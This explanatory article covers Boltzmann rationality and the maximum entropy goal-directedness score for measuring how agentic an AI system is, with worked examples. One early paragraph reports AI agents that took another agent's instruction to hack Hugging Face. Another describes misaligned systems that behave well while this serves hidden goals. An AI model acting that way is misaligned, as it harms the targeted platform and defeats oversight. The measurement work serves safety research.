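# Boltzmann Rationality as a Measure of How Agentic an AI System Is

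## What the measure is for and the concepts it uses

Boltzmann rationality is a model of imperfect choice. An agent that fits the model takes better actions with exponentially higher probability than worse ones, so it usually, but not always, does what serves its goal. AI researchers use the model to measure how agentic a system is. They assume that the system pursues some goal in this imperfect way, predict its behaviour from that assumption, and compare the prediction with what the system does. The best-developed score of this kind is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines MEG as how much more accurately the goal hypothesis predicts the system's behaviour than a uniform guess does.

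The score measures how far a system pursues a goal, rather than which goal it pursues. Suppose an engineer watches a warehouse robot drift towards its charging dock. She may wonder whether its goal is to reach the dock or the shelf beside it, and whether it has a goal at all, since a bent wheel would also produce a drift. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the established technique for inferring a utility function from observed behaviour, helps only with the choice between dock and shelf, because it finds the goal that best fits the robot's path even if a bent wheel caused the drift.

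### Why researchers want a number

Developers try to make AI systems more agentic because agentic systems are more useful. MacDermott and colleagues point out that other researchers trace individual, systemic and catastrophic risks to the same property, and that some of these researchers want developers to build explicitly non-agentic systems. Both groups need a way to tell which systems are more goal-directed so they can check their progress.

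An operator's instructions are not enough to establish what goal an AI system is pursuing. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) notes that another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. Investigators reconstructed the episode from transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. Levine adds that newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down, so investigators have to rely more on what the systems do.

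Behaviour is imperfect evidence of a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system may be misaligned, meaning that its goals don't fit its developers' intentions, and still behave well for as long as doing so serves those goals. A measure based only on behaviour has the same limitation. It can still reveal a goal that shows in the system's actions, and it requires anyone who suspects a hidden goal to state what behaviour they would expect from it.

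The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, lists "goal-pursuing" among the model tendencies that may give rise to systemic risk. The entry is a single line that also covers power-seeking and harmful resistance to goal modification, so an evaluator who wants to act on it has to decide how much goal-pursuit is a lot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make the general case for such grades. They argue, about autonomy, that applying one standard to very different agents creates needless barriers in some cases and dangerous gaps in oversight in others, and they model their grades on the six-level scale for self-driving cars.

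A popular metric for AI agents, the time horizon, measures their competence. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes about half the time. Levine reports that on one suite of software tasks, the time horizon of AI systems grew from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. The metric doesn't define what it means for a system to have a goal, and because people set the tasks, it doesn't show whether a system might pursue a goal that nobody set.

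Goal-directedness is only part of agency, too. On the standard philosophical theory, agency is the capacity for action that mental states such as goals explain, which is why MacDermott and colleagues treat the pursuit of goals as a critical aspect of it. Computer scientists usually want more. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of the term "agent" and survey five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of one:

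- environmental interaction
- learning and adaptation
- autonomy
- goal-directed behaviour
- temporal coherence, meaning consistency of memory, context and intent over time

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four qualities to describe agency: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A system can easily be strong in some qualities of agency and weak in others. A chess program that no longer learns, always plays for checkmate and can do nothing else would look strongly goal-directed but rank low on generality and adaptation. MEG measures only goal-directedness, not agency as a whole.

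### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that we are justified in saying a machine has a goal if doing so helps us predict its behavior successfully. MEG is an attempt to quantify this idea.

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical makeup. Someone who takes the design stance ignores that makeup and assumes the thing will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.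 Nobody is perfectly rational, so the predictor starts from the ideal and revises downward. Dennett set aside the hard question of how to revise, and a model of noisy choice such as Boltzmann rationality is one answer.

Dennett concluded that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that it doesn't have to meet any further condition.

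*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three of Dennett's examples. One is a stone falling along a parabola. One could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but that would not explain why its path has that shape. Newtonian physics gives the path directly, so the intentional stance adds nothing here.

A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" both describe it well and are about equally simple. But the second description holds only while the machinery around the thermostat stays the same. Levine imagines connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it would cool the room further whenever the room got too cold.

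The intentional stance is useful for predicting game-playing computers. Dennett's example is a chess program that does not take a knight because it would lose a rook a few moves later. Most chess positions allow many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so an observer who assumes that the program wants to win can rule out nearly all the others. This probabilistic prediction is useful even when it does not identify a single move. Orseau and colleagues instead use the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

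One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett raised it himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. He replied that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. This is a good reply, but it makes whether something counts as an agent a matter of degree. Dennett granted that the stance helps a little even with lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. If the stance helps slightly with lightning and a great deal with people, a yes-or-no answer loses most of the information about how well it works.

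Philosophers have also worried that goals on this account exist only in the observer's interpretation. Robert Nozick asked Dennett whether people would have no beliefs from the point of view of Martians clever enough to predict human beings particle by particle. Dennett thought the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of finger and voice, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures what those movements have in common. On his view, an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Orseau and colleagues lean the other way, holding that whether to class something as an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation.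 Both positions are partly right about a numerical score, because the arithmetic is objective once the observer has fixed the assumptions that go into it.

### A mouse, some cheese and the vocabulary

MacDermott and colleagues explain their measure with the example of a mouse at the centre of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse smells which side the cheese is on, then goes towards it 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time. The observer hypothesises that the mouse wants the cheese.

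A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the cheese is on the left, this mouse's policy is to go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. When the cheese is on the right, these probabilities are reversed. A *utility function* scores outcomes and serves as a hypothesis about what a system is trying to achieve. Here it gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise, but the mouse need not have these numbers in its head. *Expected utility* is the average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For this mouse it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 1 for a mouse that never errs.

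A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of what affects what, in which the observer labels each variable as a chance event, a decision or a utility. In the mouse's diagram, arrows run from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, and from both of these to whether the mouse gets the cheese, which determines the utility. The diagram specifies the probabilities for everything except the decision, and a policy supplies those for the decision. A plain causal graph of the same events would show that the move depends on the smell. By labelling the move a decision and attaching a utility to the cheese, the observer adds the hypothesis that the mouse moves as it does in order to get the cheese.

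A *Markov decision process* describes a system that makes a series of choices. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action, may receive a reward (utility that arrives step by step), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For example, the next square of a robot crossing a grid depends only on its current square and its move, not on how it got there. In a partially observable version, the system cannot see the state directly. MacDermott and colleagues give a longer mouse example of this, where the mouse does not know where it is and has to smell for the cheese before each of two moves.

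The last two terms concern prediction. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a random choice is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has none. *Cross-entropy* measures how badly a forecast q does when the true probabilities are p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Suppose it rains on nine days out of ten. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance every day has a cross-entropy of about 0.33 nats per day, and one who always says 50% has 0.69. Lower is better, and forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest possible value.

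Under cross-entropy, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A mouse that pursued cheese perfectly would never walk away from it, but this mouse does so one time in five. The hypothesis that it pursues cheese perfectly therefore receives an infinite penalty the first time it walks away, even though the mouse plainly has some tendency to go for the cheese.

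### What the observer has to choose

To give such a mouse credit, the observer needs a noise model, an account of how a goal-seeker errs. Under Boltzmann rationality, errors that lose more reward are rarer. Orseau and colleagues use a different model, in which the system takes a best action with some fixed probability and otherwise picks among the remaining actions at random, however bad they are. The two models can make identical predictions about the mouse when it has two moves, but their predictions differ once there is a third move that earns, say, half the cheese.

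The observer must then choose the temperature, which is the amount of noise in the mouse's choices. At a temperature near zero, the modelled mouse almost always makes the best choice, and at a very high temperature it chooses almost at random. The observer can fix the temperature in advance or use the value that best fits the behaviour.

Anyone using the measure must also choose which utility functions to consider as explanations of the behaviour. For the mouse, one function might reward reaching the cheese and another reaching the left-hand wall. If the list also includes a desire to move exactly as the mouse moved, the mouse will count as rational whatever it does, which is the same problem as with the lectern.

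The environment model matters as much as the goal. It is the observer's account of the available actions, their consequences and what the system can observe. Suppose the observer does not realise that the mouse can smell, and records only whether it goes left or right. The cheese is on each side half the time, so the mouse goes left on half the trials (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5), and its choices look random to the observer.

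The baseline is the prediction that the goal hypothesis has to beat. MacDermott and colleagues use a uniform guess, which gives every action the same probability. Dennett's treatment of the lectern suggests a stricter test, in which the goal hypothesis must improve on what the observer could have predicted without it. The rule "turn towards the smell four times out of five" doesn't mention a goal, but it predicts this mouse's behaviour exactly as well as any theory about its love of cheese. The mouse's score is therefore positive when the baseline is a uniform guess, but zero when the baseline is this rule.

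## The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

Suppose the mouse now has three moves. One leads to a whole piece of cheese, one to half a piece and one to nothing. The observer's hypothesis is that the mouse wants as much cheese as possible, so she gives these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of action a in situation s is

π(a | s) = exp(β · EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′, s))

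Here EU(a, s) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Its inverse, 1/β, is the temperature.

At β = 2, the three exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. They add up to 11.11, so the mouse goes for the whole piece with probability 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Other values of β give the following probabilities:

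| β | Whole piece | Half piece | Nothing | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| −2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 0.21 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.96 |
| ∞ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

When β is zero, every exponential equals 1 and the mouse moves at random. As β grows, the best action becomes more probable, and in the limit the mouse always takes it. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability equally. When β is negative, worse actions are more probable, and at minus infinity the mouse always takes the worst one. A strongly negative β would describe a mouse that reliably avoids cheese.

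Dividing one probability by another gives the odds between two actions:

π(a | s) / π(b | s) = exp(β · [EU(a, s) − EU(b, s)])

The odds depend only on the difference in utility, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change them, while doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. In simple cases, β is easy to fit from the odds. The mouse in the previous section went towards the cheese 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and its two outcomes had utilities of +1 and −1, a difference of 2. Setting exp(2β) = 4 gives β = log 2 ≈ 0.69, the value MacDermott and colleagues report.

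Orseau and colleagues use a noise model called ε-greedy, in which all mistakes are equally likely, however much utility they lose, and ε is the probability of a mistake. (In many versions, ε is instead the probability of picking at random from all the actions, including the best one.) An ε-greedy mouse with ε = 0.28 gets the same average utility as the Boltzmann mouse with β = 2, but it ends up with half a piece 14% of the time and with nothing 14% of the time. The Boltzmann mouse ends up with half a piece 24.5% of the time and with nothing only 9% of the time. ε-greedy noise would make a car as likely to drive into a wall as to miss a turn.

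Which model predicts better depends on where the mistakes come from. Programmers often build ε-greedy noise into a learning system so that it tries actions it would otherwise rarely take. For such a system, ε-greedy is the correct model, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise may still detect the goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on ε-greedy policies in a small grid world, with ε between 0.1 and 0.9, and the scores fell towards zero as the policies became more random.

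### Deriving the formula from maximum entropy

Many other formulas would make better actions more likely. One argument for the exponential starts from how little the observer knows. Suppose she knows only that the mouse gets an average utility of 0.79. Infinitely many policies fit that fact. The mouse might go for the whole piece 79% of the time and for nothing 21% of the time, but an observer who assumed this would be assuming without evidence that it never goes for the half piece.

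Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that one should choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. MacDermott and colleagues adopt this principle because it minimizes unnecessary assumptions. The policy that never goes for the half piece has an entropy of 0.517 nats, the ε-greedy policy with the same average has 0.792, and the Boltzmann policy has 0.832, the highest possible for that average. Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention another justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary may pick the true probabilities from all those that fit the known facts, the maximum entropy forecast has the lowest expected logarithmic penalty.

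The exponential comes out of a short calculation. Write p(a) for the probability of action a, u(a) for its expected utility and ū for the known average. The task is to maximise −Σ p(a) log p(a) while keeping Σ p(a) = 1 and Σ p(a) u(a) = ū. The standard method is to add each constraint to the quantity being maximised, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier:

−Σ p(a) log p(a) + β · (Σ p(a) u(a) − ū) + λ · (Σ p(a) − 1)

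At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(a) is zero:

−log p(a) − 1 + β · u(a) + λ = 0

and therefore

p(a) = exp(β · u(a)) · exp(λ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the Boltzmann formula, and β is the multiplier on the average. The observer doesn't have to assume a value for β, because the average determines it. In this example, an average of 0.79 requires β = 2. She can repeat this for every average the mouse could attain to get a family of policies for all levels of competence at getting cheese.

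The argument is about what an observer should assume when she knows only an average, not about what happens inside the mouse. If she also knew that the mouse never turns right, she would have to add that constraint, and the maximum entropy policy would change.

### Deriving it from Luce's axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice itself, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), under which the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. The economist Daniel McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) describes how the axiom entered economics, where the resulting formula is known as the multinomial logit model.

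The Boltzmann mouse satisfies the axiom. At β = 2 it chooses the half piece over nothing at odds of 2.72 to 1, whether or not a whole piece is available. The ε-greedy mouse violates the axiom. When it can choose only between the half piece and nothing, it takes the half piece 72% of the time. When a whole piece is also available, it chooses the half piece and nothing equally often, because both are now mistakes.

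Luce's axiom implies a rule more general than the Boltzmann model. Pick any option as a reference and let v(a) be the odds of choosing option a over it. Under the axiom, these odds don't depend on which other options are available, so the probability of choosing a from any set of options is v(a) divided by the sum of the v's in that set. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) states that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when such numbers exist, and that the numbers are unique except for a common multiplier.

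The axiom does not determine how v relates to utility. An option's v could be the square of its utility, for example. To get the exponential, the observer must also assume that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their utilities. This is reasonable because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, and a rule based on squares would give different odds if she added 10 to every utility.

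Now write ψ(d) for the odds when the difference is d. The odds of the whole piece against nothing must equal the odds of the whole piece against the half piece, multiplied by the odds of the half piece against nothing. In general, then,

ψ(x + y) = ψ(x) · ψ(y)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero. At β = 2, each half-piece step multiplies the odds by 2.72, so the two steps together multiply the odds by 7.39.

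A third derivation puts the noise in the chooser's perception. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that people perceive each option's value with a random error and choose whichever option seems best at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the choices follow Luce's rule exactly. Yellott proved that no other distribution gives this result once people choose among three options as well as two. McFadden adds that Thurstone's model is formally equivalent to one in which people make no errors but differ in their fixed tastes, so we can't conclude from variation in pooled data that any one chooser is noisy.

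### Sequences of choices

For a system that makes several choices in a row, the observer has to decide how much a move is worth when its payoff depends on later moves. Ordinary planning answers this with the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the value of the best action available there. That assumes the system will act perfectly from then on, which a noisy system won't. The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum with a smoother function:

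Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. Q is the value of an action and V the value of a state. At the last step there is no next state, so Q is just the reward, and the observer works backwards to compute Q for earlier steps. The system then chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula with Q in place of expected utility, which gives the *soft-optimal policy*.

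Gleave and Toyer describe the function in the second line as a soft maximum. For positive β it is never below the value of the best action, and with n actions it exceeds that value by at most log(n)/β. It can also be written as

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a) + (1/β) · H(π)

The first term is the average value of the actions the system will take. The second is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the choice in that state is more random.

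A two-step example shows the effect of the bonus. A mouse first chooses between two tunnels. The left one leads to a chamber with one bowl of food, and the right one to a chamber with three. Each bowl has a utility of 1, the mouse can eat from only one, and β = 1. An ordinary planner values both chambers at 1 and is indifferent between the tunnels. Under the soft Bellman equation, the left chamber is worth 1 and the right chamber is worth log(3e) = 1 + log 3 ≈ 2.10. The odds of choosing the right tunnel are therefore exp(2.10 − 1) ≈ 3 to 1, so the mouse takes it 75% of the time.

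Maximising entropy over the whole sequence requires this. Every plan gives the mouse a utility of 1, so the constraint on utility rules nothing out, and the observer should spread her forecast as evenly as possible across the plans. If she predicted that the mouse takes each tunnel half the time, the first choice would contribute 0.69 nats of entropy and the choice among three bowls would contribute 1.10 nats on half of the trials, for a total of 1.24. Predicting that it goes right 75% of the time gives each plan a probability of 1/4 and raises the total to 1.39, the highest possible with four plans. The bonus in V makes the first choice depend on how much randomness is possible later.

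The bonus can outweigh real losses. Suppose the single bowl on the left is better, with a utility of 1.5. At β = 1 the soft-optimal mouse still turns right 65% of the time, although it gets less food there. At β = 5 the bonus shrinks to 0.22 and the mouse turns right only 20% of the time. At low values of β, the hypothesis that a mouse wants food therefore also predicts that it favours places with many ways to get food. A real mouse with the same goal may not favour them.

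The entropy in these calculations covers only the system's own choices, given what it knows when it makes each one. Brian Ziebart, who developed the method for inverse reinforcement learning, called it *causal entropy*. Gleave and Toyer explain that if the observer also counted the randomness of the environment, she would predict that the system favours actions with uncertain results. When nothing is left to chance, as with the four plans above, the probability of a complete path is proportional to exp(β × total utility). Applying that formula where chance plays a part similarly gives too much probability to gambles that happen to pay off, such as taking a risky shortcut instead of a long but safe route.

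MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in any Markov decision process, each attainable level of expected utility has exactly one maximum entropy policy. That policy is soft-optimal for some β between minus infinity and infinity, where β = 0 means uniformly random choice. An observer can therefore consider every degree of competence at a goal by varying β alone.

### An argument from axioms

The entropy bonus conflicts with standard expected utility theory, in which a lottery is worth the weighted average of its prizes. A random draw among three bowls worth 1 each is worth 1, yet the soft Bellman equation gives the chamber that holds them a value of 2.10. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying the averaging rule only to randomness that the environment imposes on the agent, and not to the agent's own choices. The extra 1.10 is then the value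 to the agent of choosing a bowl itself rather than having one assigned.

Pitis assumes four axioms:

- The agent ranks fixed plans, and lotteries over such plans, by expected utility.
- If two plans begin with the same action, the agent prefers the one with the better continuation.
- Choice satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in two senses. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
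- Better actions are always more probable, and improving an action never makes the set of actions less valuable.

The theorem covers finite Markov decision processes in which the agent discounts future utility and has at least three actions. It also assumes that the agent averages over the possible next states even when it will choose at random in them. Under these conditions, an agent that meets the first two axioms also meets the last two if and only if, for some positive β, it follows the Boltzmann policy and values states by the soft Bellman equation. The proof also yields the size of the bonus, which is entropy divided by β.

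The theorem fails with only two actions. Without a third action through which to multiply odds, we can't get from ψ(x) · ψ(y) to ψ(x + y), so many increasing functions of the difference would work as well as the exponential. Thurstone's original model, with normally distributed errors, uses one such function. The derivation of the bonus also needs a third action. Pitis builds up a set of three actions one at a time and requires its total value to be the same whichever order the last two are added in. Only the entropy bonus meets this requirement. In the chamber with three bowls at β = 1, the first bowl is worth 1, the second adds 0.69 and the third adds 0.41.

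How convincing this is depends mostly on the second half of the independence axiom, which links an action's probability to the value lost by removing it. Pitis calls this a strong assumption on which much of the result depends, and grants that the axioms don't explain why the ability to choose should be valuable. An agent that always takes the best action violates the fourth axiom, since it gives all inferior actions the same probability, zero. Few people would call such an agent irrational, and Pitis treats the choice between the ordinary and the soft Bellman equation as a design decision.

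Luce wanted to model how people choose, whereas Pitis uses the axioms to say how an agent ought to choose. A designer who accepts them has a reason to build Boltzmann agents, but the theorem is not evidence that a mouse or an existing language model behaves like one, so an observer has to check that separately. Pitis suggests testing the independence axiom by adding or removing other actions and seeing whether the odds between two fixed actions change. The theorem also doesn't support every value of β that goes into MEG, because the fourth axiom requires better actions to be more probable, which excludes zero and negative values. For those values, the observer has only the maximum entropy argument.

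### Near-duplicate actions

The independence axiom gives bad predictions when some of the options are nearly the same. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard example. A commuter can travel by car or by bus, and both take equally long, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Suppose that some of the buses are red and the rest are blue, and that the observer lists them as separate options. The model then gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the buses differ only in color.

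McFadden traces the objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, and illustrates it with a choice between a bicycle and a pony. If people are evenly split between the two, adding a second bicycle in another colour should leave the pony with half of the choices and each bicycle with a quarter, but Luce's rule gives the pony a third. Changing the noise distribution alone won't solve the problem, because every model has it if the probabilities depend only on each option's average appeal and not on how similar the options are.

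Duplicates distort the choice probabilities only when some options have more copies than others. Yellott imagines someone who may take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the host puts out ten of each instead, the total probability of choosing coffee stays the same under Luce's rule.

In language, some options often have more near-copies than others. Pitis considers a language model that chooses among eleven equally good replies, of which ten are paraphrases of one another and one makes a different point. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the distinct reply about 9% at every β, because it makes equally good replies equally probable. A language model that first decided which point to make, and then how to word it, might choose the distinct reply half the time. It could be pursuing its goal just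 as well, but the Boltzmann prediction would fit it badly, so the way an observer counts actions can change the score.

The usual repair is the nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in 1978. The observer sorts similar actions into groups called nests. The system first chooses a nest and then an action within it. Inside nest k, the Boltzmann formula applies with that nest's own parameter β_k. The probability of choosing the nest itself is proportional to exp(μ · V_k), where V_k is the soft maximum of the values in the nest,

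V_k = (1/β_k) · log Σ exp(β_k · Q(a))

and μ sets how sharply the system discriminates between nests.

If the ten paraphrases are in one nest and the distinct reply is in another, the odds of choosing a paraphrase over the distinct reply are 10 to the power μ/β_k, to 1. When μ equals β_k, the odds are 10 to 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model. When μ is half of β_k, the odds drop to about 3.2 to 1 and the paraphrases receive 76% of the probability. When μ is a tenth of β_k, they receive 56%, and as the ratio approaches zero their share approaches one half, as it would if they counted as a single reply. But the observer has to decide which actions belong together, and each nest adds a parameter that she can adjust to fit the behaviour.

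## How predictive success becomes a score

Once the observer has chosen a utility function and listed the available actions, she can calculate the system's score. MacDermott and colleagues call it known-utility MEG, because she names the utility function in advance instead of searching through a class of them. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every expected utility that some policy could attain, she finds the policy with the highest entropy that attains it.
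2. From these policies, she picks the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.
3. She subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess.

Written as a formula, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π\*(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π\* ranges over the policies from the first step. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, s is what the system observes when it makes a decision, and n is the number of actions it can choose from. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its own policy. The first logarithm is the accuracy of the prediction, or negative cross-entropy. It can't exceed zero, and higher is better.

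### Scoring the mouse

For the mouse that goes towards the cheese on 80% of trials, the policies from the first step are the Boltzmann policies. The best predictor is the one with β = log 2 ≈ 0.69, which also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its accuracy is

0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gives each move a probability of one half, so its accuracy is log(1/2) = −0.69. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. (MacDermott and colleagues label the best predictor with the number 0.8, which is its probability of going towards the cheese. Their notation calls for its expected utility, which is 0.6. The score is the same either way.)

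A mouse that always finds the cheese fits β = ∞. The prediction is then always right, its accuracy is zero, and the score is 0.69 nats. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| Trials on which the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
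| 99% | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |

The score rises faster as success approaches 100%. The 80% mouse gets 60% of the utility that a perfect mouse gets, but only 28% of its score. Going from 90% to 100% success adds almost as much to the score as going from 50% to 90%. In general, a small gain in expected utility raises the score by β times the gain, and β increases as mistakes become rarer.

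### Only the average utility counts

The score has a property that is easy to miss in the two-move example. Gleave and Toyer derive a formula for the accuracy of a soft-optimal policy over a whole sequence of choices. With β written out, it is

accuracy = β · (expected utility of the observed policy − V(start))

where V(start) is the soft value of the situation in which the system begins. For the 80% mouse, V(start) is 1.32, and 0.69 × (0.6 − 1.32) gives −0.50 again. V(start) depends on the utility function, the environment and β, but not on the mouse. The observed policy enters the formula only through its expected utility, so any two policies with the same expected utility get the same score.

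In the earlier example, the Boltzmann mouse, the ε-greedy mouse and the mouse that never goes for the half piece could each choose a whole piece of cheese, half a piece or nothing, and all averaged a utility of 0.79. All three score 0.27 nats. The mouse that never goes for the half piece is much easier to predict than the others, and an observer who knew its exact policy would beat a uniform guess by 0.58 nats. But wanting as much cheese as possible doesn't explain why it avoids the half piece, so the score doesn't count that regularity.

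In the extreme case, a mouse always takes the half piece. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because its average utility is 0.5, the same as that of a mouse that moves at random. This seems right for the hypothesis that the mouse wants as much cheese as possible, since it always passes up the bigger piece. If the hypothesis were instead that the mouse wants exactly half a piece, the score would be log 3, or 1.10 nats.

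### The algorithm

In a long task there are far too many policies to search one by one. In a Markov decision process the observer doesn't have to, because the highest-entropy policies for a given goal differ only in β. MacDermott and colleagues give a short procedure for finding the best value:

1. Start with any β.
2. Use the soft Bellman equation to find the soft-optimal policy for that β. (This step is called soft value iteration.)
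3. Compute the expected utility of the observed policy minus that of the soft-optimal policy.
4. Add this difference, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, to β.
5. Repeat from step 2 until β settles, then return the accuracy minus that of a uniform guess.

The difference in step 3 is the derivative of the accuracy with respect to β. β should rise if the real mouse gets more cheese than the modelled one, because the model is then too random, and fall if the real mouse gets less. For the 80% mouse, suppose the observer starts at β = 0 with a learning rate of 1. The modelled mouse moves at random and averages 0, while the real one averages 0.6, so β becomes 0.6. The modelled mouse now averages 0.54, so β rises to 0.66. The next two values of β are 0.683 and 0.689, and it approaches log 2, where both mice average 0.6.

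The accuracy is a concave function of β, so its graph has no dips and the procedure can't get stuck at a wrong answer. Raising β never makes the modelled system worse at its goal, so the difference in step 3 never increases as β grows and changes sign at most once. If the observed policy is optimal, the difference stays positive and β grows without limit, but the score still converges. For the perfect mouse, the score is already 0.691 at β = 3, against a final value of 0.693.

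A task with two decisions shows what soft value iteration adds. Suppose the cheese is two steps away, and the mouse can see where it is and has time for only two steps. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. At each step it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so it reaches the cheese on 64% of trials. At the best-fitting β of 1.67, the soft-optimal policy takes a correct first step with probability 0.76 and, after a correct first step, a correct second step with probability 0.84. After a wrong first step the cheese is out of reach, so the policy's second step is random.

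The score is 0.34 nats, slightly less than the 0.39 that two separate choices at 80% would give. It is lower because the real mouse still heads for the cheese when it can no longer get there. That behaviour is pointless if the only goal is to reach the cheese, so the model fails to predict it.

MacDermott and colleagues adapted this method from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to estimate an unknown utility function. In that method, the observer lists several features of outcomes, such as distance travelled or food eaten, and looks for the highest-entropy policy that matches the demonstrator's average on every feature. The fitted weights on those features give the estimated utility function. To compute known-utility MEG, the observer fixes the utility function first, so she has only one average to match and one number to fit. The utility function can also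 be any function of the outcomes, not only a weighted sum of features.

### Estimating the score from recorded behaviour

An observer often has recordings of what a system did rather than its exact policy. She can then average over the recorded trajectories instead of the policy. She still needs to be able to run other policies in the environment, because the soft Bellman equation depends on the consequences of actions the system may never have taken.

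MacDermott and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased and consistent. Consistency means that it approaches the true score as the recordings accumulate. The estimate is unbiased for any β chosen in advance, but fitting β to the same recordings biases it upwards, because the observer picks whichever value happens to fit them best. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of zero. In ten trials it will often go towards the cheese six or seven times by luck, and the fitted β will then imply a slight preference for cheese. Over many such experiments, the estimated score averages 0.05 nats per trial. With a hundred trials, the bias is about a tenth as large.

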